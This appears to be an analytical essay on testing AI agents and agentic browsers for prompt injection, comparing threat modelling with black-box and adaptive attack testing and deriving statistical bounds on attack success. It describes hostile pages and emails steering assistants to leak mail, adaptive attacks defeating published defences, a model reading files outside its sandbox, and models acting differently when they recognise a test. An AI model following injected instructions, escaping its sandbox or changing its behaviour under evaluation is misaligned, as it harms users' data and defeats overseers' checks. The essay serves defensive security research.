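The two main zones in the Comet audit did not separate Gmail from the other websites the user had logged in to. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), which analysed browser agents in general, drew finer boundaries. It put the assistant's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, and the wider internet in separate zones, and treated each website the user visits as its own zone.

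The analysts then described four kinds of unwanted movement between these zones:

- untrusted content enters the conversation
- private data from a website enters the conversation
- data from the conversation changes something on the user's websites or in the browser
- data from the conversation leaves for the internet

Three of these movements correspond to Willison's lethal trifecta. The exception is the one in which the conversation changes the user's websites or browser. Trail of Bits showed that a hostile page could get an assistant to log the user into an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. It also showed that an attacker could fill a user's browsing history with sites the user never chose to visit. A tester who looked only for the trifecta could miss both attacks, because neither begins by stealing anything. Listing every direction in which data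 can move helps avoid this.

Trail of Bits demonstrated its attacks on several real browsers but didn't name them, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Readers therefore can't check the results against particular products. The firm also noticed that many browsers with built-in agents run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. A list of components and their versions would reveal this ordinary weakness.

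The analysis led to a proposed design rule. Browsers already restrict how one website can read data from another, and Trail of Bits would extend that restriction to agents by keeping track of which sites have contributed to a conversation:

| Sites that have contributed | Where the agent may send requests |
|---|---|
| None | Anywhere |
| One | Only to that site |
| Two or more | Nowhere |

The rule should have stopped the Comet attacks, because the assistant could not have gone from the hostile page to Gmail. It would also stop the mail assistant from checking whether the user's hotel has parking, because after reading the booking email the assistant could send requests only to the mail service and couldn't open the hotel's page. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible and says it needs more research. The approach looks very restrictive for an assistant whose main use is to combine information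 from different sites.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) combined a conceptual analysis with experiments on seven browsers, and found a wide variety of design decisions about how agents can interact with web pages. A tester can use a general threat model to decide what to check, but has to check each browser separately to learn how it behaves.

### What each approach needs and misses

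| | Black-box testing | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A running product, an account and permission | A description of the design, and ideally time with the developers |
| What it finds first | Attacks that work on the routes the tester tries | Missing boundaries and excessive permissions |
| What it tends to miss | Servers, rarely used features and attacks that happened to fail | Coding mistakes, false assumptions and quirks of the model |
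| Main cost | Repeated attempts and retests | Expert time at the start and an update after each design change |
| Proof of real effect | Strong for the attack shown | None until someone tests it |

The best argument for threat modelling is that it can remove a whole class of flaws before anyone uses the product. Trail of Bits warns that without it, companies fix one reported bug and soon receive another report with the same cause. An analyst with a complete diagram of the system can also see what outsiders have to infer. For example, cereblab needed canaries, traffic captures and several corrections to establish that Grok Build uploaded whole projects, which an accurate diagram would have shown directly.

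Design analysis also suits the predictable parts of an agent. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the model and the software that directs its steps, which can fail in ways that are hard to predict, from the tools and the environment where code runs, which suit conventional controls. If a sandbox has no connection to the mailbox, reviewers can tell from the design that its code cannot read mail, without running hundreds of injections. Only tests can measure how the model responds to a hostile email.

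The case for black-box testing is that it examines the product itself, whereas a diagram shows what developers believe they built. A diagram of Claude for Chrome would probably have shown a real user's click where the code accepted a fake one. Developers' assumptions can also be wrong, and a threat model built on a wrong assumption would repeat it. For example, the team behind the GitHub assistant that IBM tested assumed that a tag meant blanket consent.

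Testing also doesn't depend on the maker's cooperation. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, but Brave and cereblab did their testing uninvited. A company can argue at length about how likely a threat model's scenario is, but it is much harder to dismiss a video of an email being stolen.

Costs are difficult to compare. The sums CodeWall and Rehberger gave for their tests leave out the testers' time, and Trail of Bits doesn't give a price for the Comet audit. A threat model also needs upkeep. In *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), Trail of Bits tells teams that add a component to record every new data flow, list each way an attacker could reach the component, and check whether it creates a new trust zone. If the mail assistant gained a calendar, its developers would have to repeat these steps for the calendar, including for invitations from strangers. Tests also go out of date, but a tester can rerun an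 old attack without understanding what changed.

### Evidence from ordinary software

A fair comparison would give the same AI product to several teams, some working from the design and some from outside. The nearest evidence comes from *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which compared four ways of finding flaws in OpenMRS, a conventional medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Three were black-box methods and the fourth examined source code, so the study did not test threat modelling.

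| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by hand from a written plan | 37 | 32 | 0.69 |
| Exploring by hand without a plan | 185 | 165 | 2.22 |
| Automated attacks on the running system | 23 | 17 | 0.55 |
| Automated scanning of the source code | 823 | 142 | 1.17 |

Scanning the source code found by far the most flaws, but people exploring from outside found more of the severe ones. The two kinds of access revealed almost entirely different flaws, with the black-box methods finding only one of the 823 that the scanners found.

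Of the four techniques, testing from a plan is the closest to working from a threat model, because the testers derived their cases from a published security standard. They found few flaws, but these covered nine of the ten categories on OWASP's list of web risks, compared with seven for each of the other techniques. This fits the idea that a systematic list improves coverage, while free exploration finds more flaws in the areas testers choose to examine.

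The ranking is unreliable. Sixty-two students did the exploring, while a small research team applied the other techniques, so the 185 flaws partly reflect the number of people looking. The hourly rates don't have this problem, because they come from student teams who tried all four techniques. However, an earlier study by Austin and colleagues, which Elder's team set out to replicate, had very different results. Across three other medical systems, planned testing found 136 flaws and exploring found 13. Of the 136, 99 concerned security logs, which were the subject of 42% of the planned tests. The flaws found with a checklist depend heavily on what its writers put in it, and the same is surely true of threat models.

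Both studies found that each technique caught flaws the others missed. That finding is more reliable than any ranking of the techniques, and the most likely to carry over to AI products.

### Where researchers have looked

If testers mostly look where access is easy, whole areas may go unexamined. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by the part of the agent they examined:

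| Part of the agent | Papers | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including prompt injection and jailbreaks | 56 | 66% |
| Reasoning and planning | 35 | 41% |
| Communication with other agents and shared data | 24 | 28% |
| Actions, including tools and running code | 4 | 4.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers cover several parts. Hossain and colleagues don't think the imbalance reflects the real risks. Researchers can attack a model's inputs with ordinary access to the model, and ready-made test sets for such attacks appeared early, but to study actions they need a working agent with realistic tools. The reviewers scored the papers' quality out of 5 on four measures, and real-world relevance had the lowest average, at 2.9.

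The figure of 4.7% is probably too low. The review's breakdown of vulnerabilities cites nine different works under actions, not four. One person classified most of the papers, although a second reviewer who checked 15 of them agreed on the type of vulnerability 94% of the time. The review also counts indirect prompt injection as an input problem even when the injected text makes an agent misuse a tool, so some research on harmful actions appears under inputs.

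Tests of real products suggest that the imbalance exists but is smaller than these figures imply. In the tests of Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and the two products IBM examined, much of the damage depended on what the agent could do after reading hostile text. Such weaknesses deserve more than a twentieth of researchers' attention. The review found no dedicated method in the literature for detecting sandbox escapes.

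Work on inputs is still justified, because most of those attacks began with a planted instruction. Published product flaws are also a biased sample, because they reflect what testers could reach and what companies would pay for. The review stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 studies by IBM, Wiz and Zenity, all of which concerned agents' actions or permissions.

A threat model can correct for some of this bias because the analyst has to consider every connection in the diagram, including those that are tedious or expensive to attack.

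### Using them together

Trail of Bits uses its threat models to direct later reviews of the same system. The Comet audit followed that order, and its results show why testing has to follow threat modelling. The threat model identified the route to the user's mail, and the tests established which texts would exploit it. The findings should then go back into the threat model. If a test shows that the mail assistant can add a calendar entry without approval, but the diagram has an approval step there, either the diagram or the code is wrong. The developers need to know which, because the same mistake may affect other tools.

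Access to the design also makes failed tests more useful. An outside tester often can't tell which part of a product stopped an attack, but someone who has the design can see which controls the attack would have met and test them one at a time.

Outsiders can do a rough version of this by drawing a diagram from their own use of the product, with question marks for the parts they can't see. If makers published their threat models, testers would have a list of assumptions to check, and customers would learn which attacks the maker had decided not to defend against. Developers would have found it useful to know, before Wiz's report, that Anthropic considers a trusted folder outside its threat model.

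For a team that can use only one approach, threat modelling is the better choice before release, because there may be nothing to test yet and the design is still easy to change. A company deciding whether to connect its staff's mailboxes to a finished product usually can't see the design, so it will learn more from a few days of careful testing with a mailbox of invented emails.

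## What a test result can and cannot establish

Suppose a tester gets the mail assistant to send a canary to an outside server and repeats the result the next day. This shows that this version of the assistant, with these settings, can leak mail. If another tester plants a hundred hostile emails and none of them causes a leak, that shows much less, because someone else may write one that works.

Casper and colleagues explain that a black-box tester can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no failures without further assumptions.

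Even a successful attack is evidence only about the product that responded to it. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher shared apparent failures of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5. This mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

### A hundred failures in a row

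A run of failures does limit how often the tested attacks can work. The formula for how many attempts a company needs to reproduce an attack also works in reverse. After *n* independent attempts that all failed, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in all 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 2.95%. If the true rate were higher, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Lower rates remain quite possible. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing in all 100 attempts and being missed.

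| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, except for very small tests.

Telling apart two rates that are both well above zero takes far more attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes a simulated task in which robots plan to move too close together in 45% of runs. At the error rates Singh chose, ruling out a rate of 46% would take at least 22,900 runs on average. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A small difference between two products' published rates may therefore be due to chance unless the tests were very large.

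Independence is a strong assumption, and Singh warns that counting attempts separately doesn't make them independent. In Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode, all 720 attempts failed, which would put the success rate below 0.42% if they were independent. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If the testers learned nothing new by repeating a scenario, they effectively had 72 attempts, and the bound rises to 4.1%. The right bound is probably between the two.

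### Attackers choose their attempts

The bound covers only attempts like those the tester made. A factory can judge a batch of bolts from a random sample, but attackers don't choose their emails at random, so a tester's sample may not represent them. For example, Auto mode resisted every planted instruction in Trajectory Labs' test, but Rehberger's misleading website often succeeded against it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how large this gap can be in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but those tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person sees how the defence responds and revises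 the next attempt.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording to keep the model on its task or discourage harmful replies | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on example attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A check that relies on something the attacker doesn't know | 2 | One bypassed in every case, the other in 76% |

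One of the trained models let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected group. An automated search broke 69% of those scenarios, and the fixed attacks broke none.

These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their attack on the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a customer of a finished product may not be able to see. They also say the filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

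The paper is much stronger as a criticism of testing. It advises developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence and report that they failed. Even then, their failure does not prove that the defence works.

Later work supports the distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks. *CART* (2026) describes a tool that uses each result to choose the next test. The tool found more failures than replaying fixed attacks did on every model where the two methods were compared, with the largest difference in tests of agents. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak tests of three recent Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes, so a test that only replayed fixed attacks would have missed most of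 them.

### Success rates by number of attempts

AI developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks came from public contests like the one that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and Gray Swan chose those that worked on many models. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once:

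| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The comparison with other companies' models isn't quite even. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general blocking filters but without its protections against prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Still, the bias would have to be large to explain the gap between 1% and 24%.

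The success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for many. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent with the same 4.7% chance, the last figure would have been about 99%. It was probably lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of an assistant's tasks and never on the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, but a hundred attempts at each task will succeed on at most half of the tasks.

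An attack's success rate depends on the kind of task as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are shares of attempts resisted, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect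 score is the relevant one for the mail assistant, because the danger comes from strangers' emails. But a customer can't learn from a single score how likely an attacker is to succeed within ten or a hundred attempts, and can't compare it with Gray Swan's figures because the attacks were different.

All these figures describe models that already have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the same month.

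### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Anthropic's September card also shows how much a result depends on the attacker. Gray Swan ran its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It then ran the same scenarios with a newer version of Shade that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The last column shows results with an added safeguard that checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All four models used step-by-step reasoning.

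| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its 8,000 attempts against Opus 5. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.0%. This estimate was precise, but it did not predict the results of the stronger attacker, which succeeded 34 times as often. The ranking also changed, since Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and worse against the stronger one.

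The safeguard cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, so a report that counted successful scenarios instead of successful attempts would have shown no improvement.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what they are attacking, and repeated attempts raise their risk of being caught. These are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast. However, attackers can often practise on their own account, where nobody else will notice the failures.

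Most of the results for Fable 5.1 come from a different model. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filters sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and every successful attack came from one of its responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filters decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have removed the most dangerous ones, so the 2,826 aren't a fair sample of the attacks.

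### How much access a tester needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so testers try the kinds they can think of and miss failures with unusual triggers. A developer that knows the test can change how the product responds to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers also can't rely on the model's own explanation of what it did.

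A tester with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, and can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Besides comparing answers, which is all an outside tester can do, a tester with the weights can check whether the model's internal state differs between the two groups. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence that the model isn't adjusting to them. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model this thoroughly.

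*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls for black-box access as a minimum and adds that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaks of the developer's secrets. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than it seems. Most attackers also work from outside, so an outside tester's successful attacks are hard to dismiss as artificial.

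Later evidence weakens one of the arguments for white-box access. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks calculated from a language model's internals are still unreliable, and they generally recommended methods that work directly on text. Contest participants who knew little about the target did better than the automated search.

Knowing a system's design did help testers, though. One of the defences Nasr and colleagues attacked ran the model a second time with a different request and compared the model's actions in the two runs. Their search beat this defence 76% of the time when they didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did. Eykholt and colleagues similarly found that access to the code sped up IBM's test but wasn't required.

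Access therefore seems to save testers time more than it makes new attacks possible. A hired tester may have two weeks, while an attacker can spend months learning the same things from outside. A short black-box test will therefore tend to underestimate what a patient attacker can do, though giving the tester the design documents can partly make up for the shorter time.

Internal testing also misses problems. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations did not, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. Casper and colleagues' most practical recommendation is that every audit should state what access the auditors had, since readers need to know this to interpret the result.

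### How long a result lasts

A hosted product can change the day after a test, as Grok Build did when xAI switched off its uploads remotely. A product's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic found weaknesses in how Claude Mythos 5 handled some child-safety topics, and largely dealt with them by rewriting the hidden instructions on claude.ai. Tests of the website before and after that rewrite would have given different results for the same model.

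Settings can change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier cards had actually used step-by-step reasoning, because the default had changed to leave reasoning on unless the tester turned it off. Reasoning can make a large difference to the results. When Opus 5 operated a screen, attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it. An outside tester could easily make the same labelling mistake, since a professional firm working with the developer did.

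A result can also go out of date while the product stays the same, because attackers improve. Shade's newer version is an example.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which looked for signs inside the model that it thought it was being tested and let this affect a real choice. The audit found these signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The audit didn't test prompt injection, so the figure may not apply to tests that do. Still, a mailbox full of invented emails may well look like a test, so testers should make it as ordinary as possible.

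Attackers may also wait. Singh analyses an attacker who does nothing until a product has passed its test, and compares this with cars built to meet emissions limits only under test conditions. Suppose the test passes a clean system with probability of at least 1 − γ, and customers then use it *H* times without further checks. If harmful events happen at rate *v* when the attacker is active and at rate *p* otherwise, the attacker can cause an expected number of extra events of at least:

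*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 uses, an active rate of 50%, no harmful events otherwise and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives 475 extra harmful events. It doesn't include the number of test attempts, so a longer test can't reduce the total unless it also makes clean systems less likely to pass.

Singh tried this on a simulated banking assistant. After the test ended, an attacker who could alter what the assistant's tools returned caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks. The assistant used an older, smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the rate may not apply to current products, but the argument doesn't depend on the model.

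Continuing to check after approval helps. In another of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw approval cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker knew its rules. The monitor also stopped some of the work, so part of the reduction came from the agent doing less.

### Which results become public

Outside testers have much more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones. If 20 people each make 100 attempts on the mail assistant with an attack that works 0.1% of the time, each has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success, so roughly two of them should succeed. If only those two publish, readers see two successful attacks and no failures. They would see the same two reports if the attack worked nine times in ten and only two people had tried it. Readers could tell these cases apart if they knew the number of attempts, but Brave and Zenity both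 left it out.

People who build defences have the opposite incentive, to report low attack success rates, as the near-zero rates in Nasr and colleagues' 12 cases suggest. Casper and colleagues add that developers mostly test unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and disclose the results selectively. Anthropic's September card is a partial exception because it includes a test in which attacks on the company's own model succeeded 90.93% of the time.

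That card also leaves out benchmark results for some older models that recent contests had targeted. Anthropic excluded these results because attacks tailored to those models would make them look worse than models the contestants never tried. That reason is sound, but customers who still use the older models lose information they might have wanted.

The best protection against selective publication is to announce a test in advance and publish the result either way.

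### What a report should state

*GreyZone* (2026) argues that anyone judging an automated attack service needs to state explicitly what counts as success and what evidence supports it. It also separates the violation the attacker wants, the content or interface they can reach, and the text they submit. A report on the mail assistant should keep these apart too, because "the attack failed" could mean that the email never arrived, that the model ignored it, or that it had an effect the tester wasn't measuring.

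Readers also need to know who or what judged the attempts. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. *CART* found that the best model for writing attacks isn't necessarily the best for judging them. It recommends keeping complete records so that others can review each finding.

A careful report of a test that found nothing might read like this:

> From 1 to 3 December 2026, one tester sent 20 differently worded emails, ten times each, to a test mailbox. The assistant, version 4.1, ran with its default approvals and filters on. An attempt succeeded if a canary from the mailbox reached the tester's server. The assistant read the email in all 200 attempts, and no canary arrived. The tester revised the wording after each failure but had no access to the assistant's design. The test did not cover attachments, calendar invitations or memory.

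For 200 independent attempts, the upper bound is about 1.5%. If the ten repeats of each email added no information, there were effectively 20 attempts, and the bound is about 14%. This range is approximate because the tester kept revising the emails. A reader can work this out from the report, and can see that a new version, a changed approval setting or a connected calendar would call for another test. Readers don't need the text of the emails for any of this, so a tester can withhold it for safety and still report everything else.
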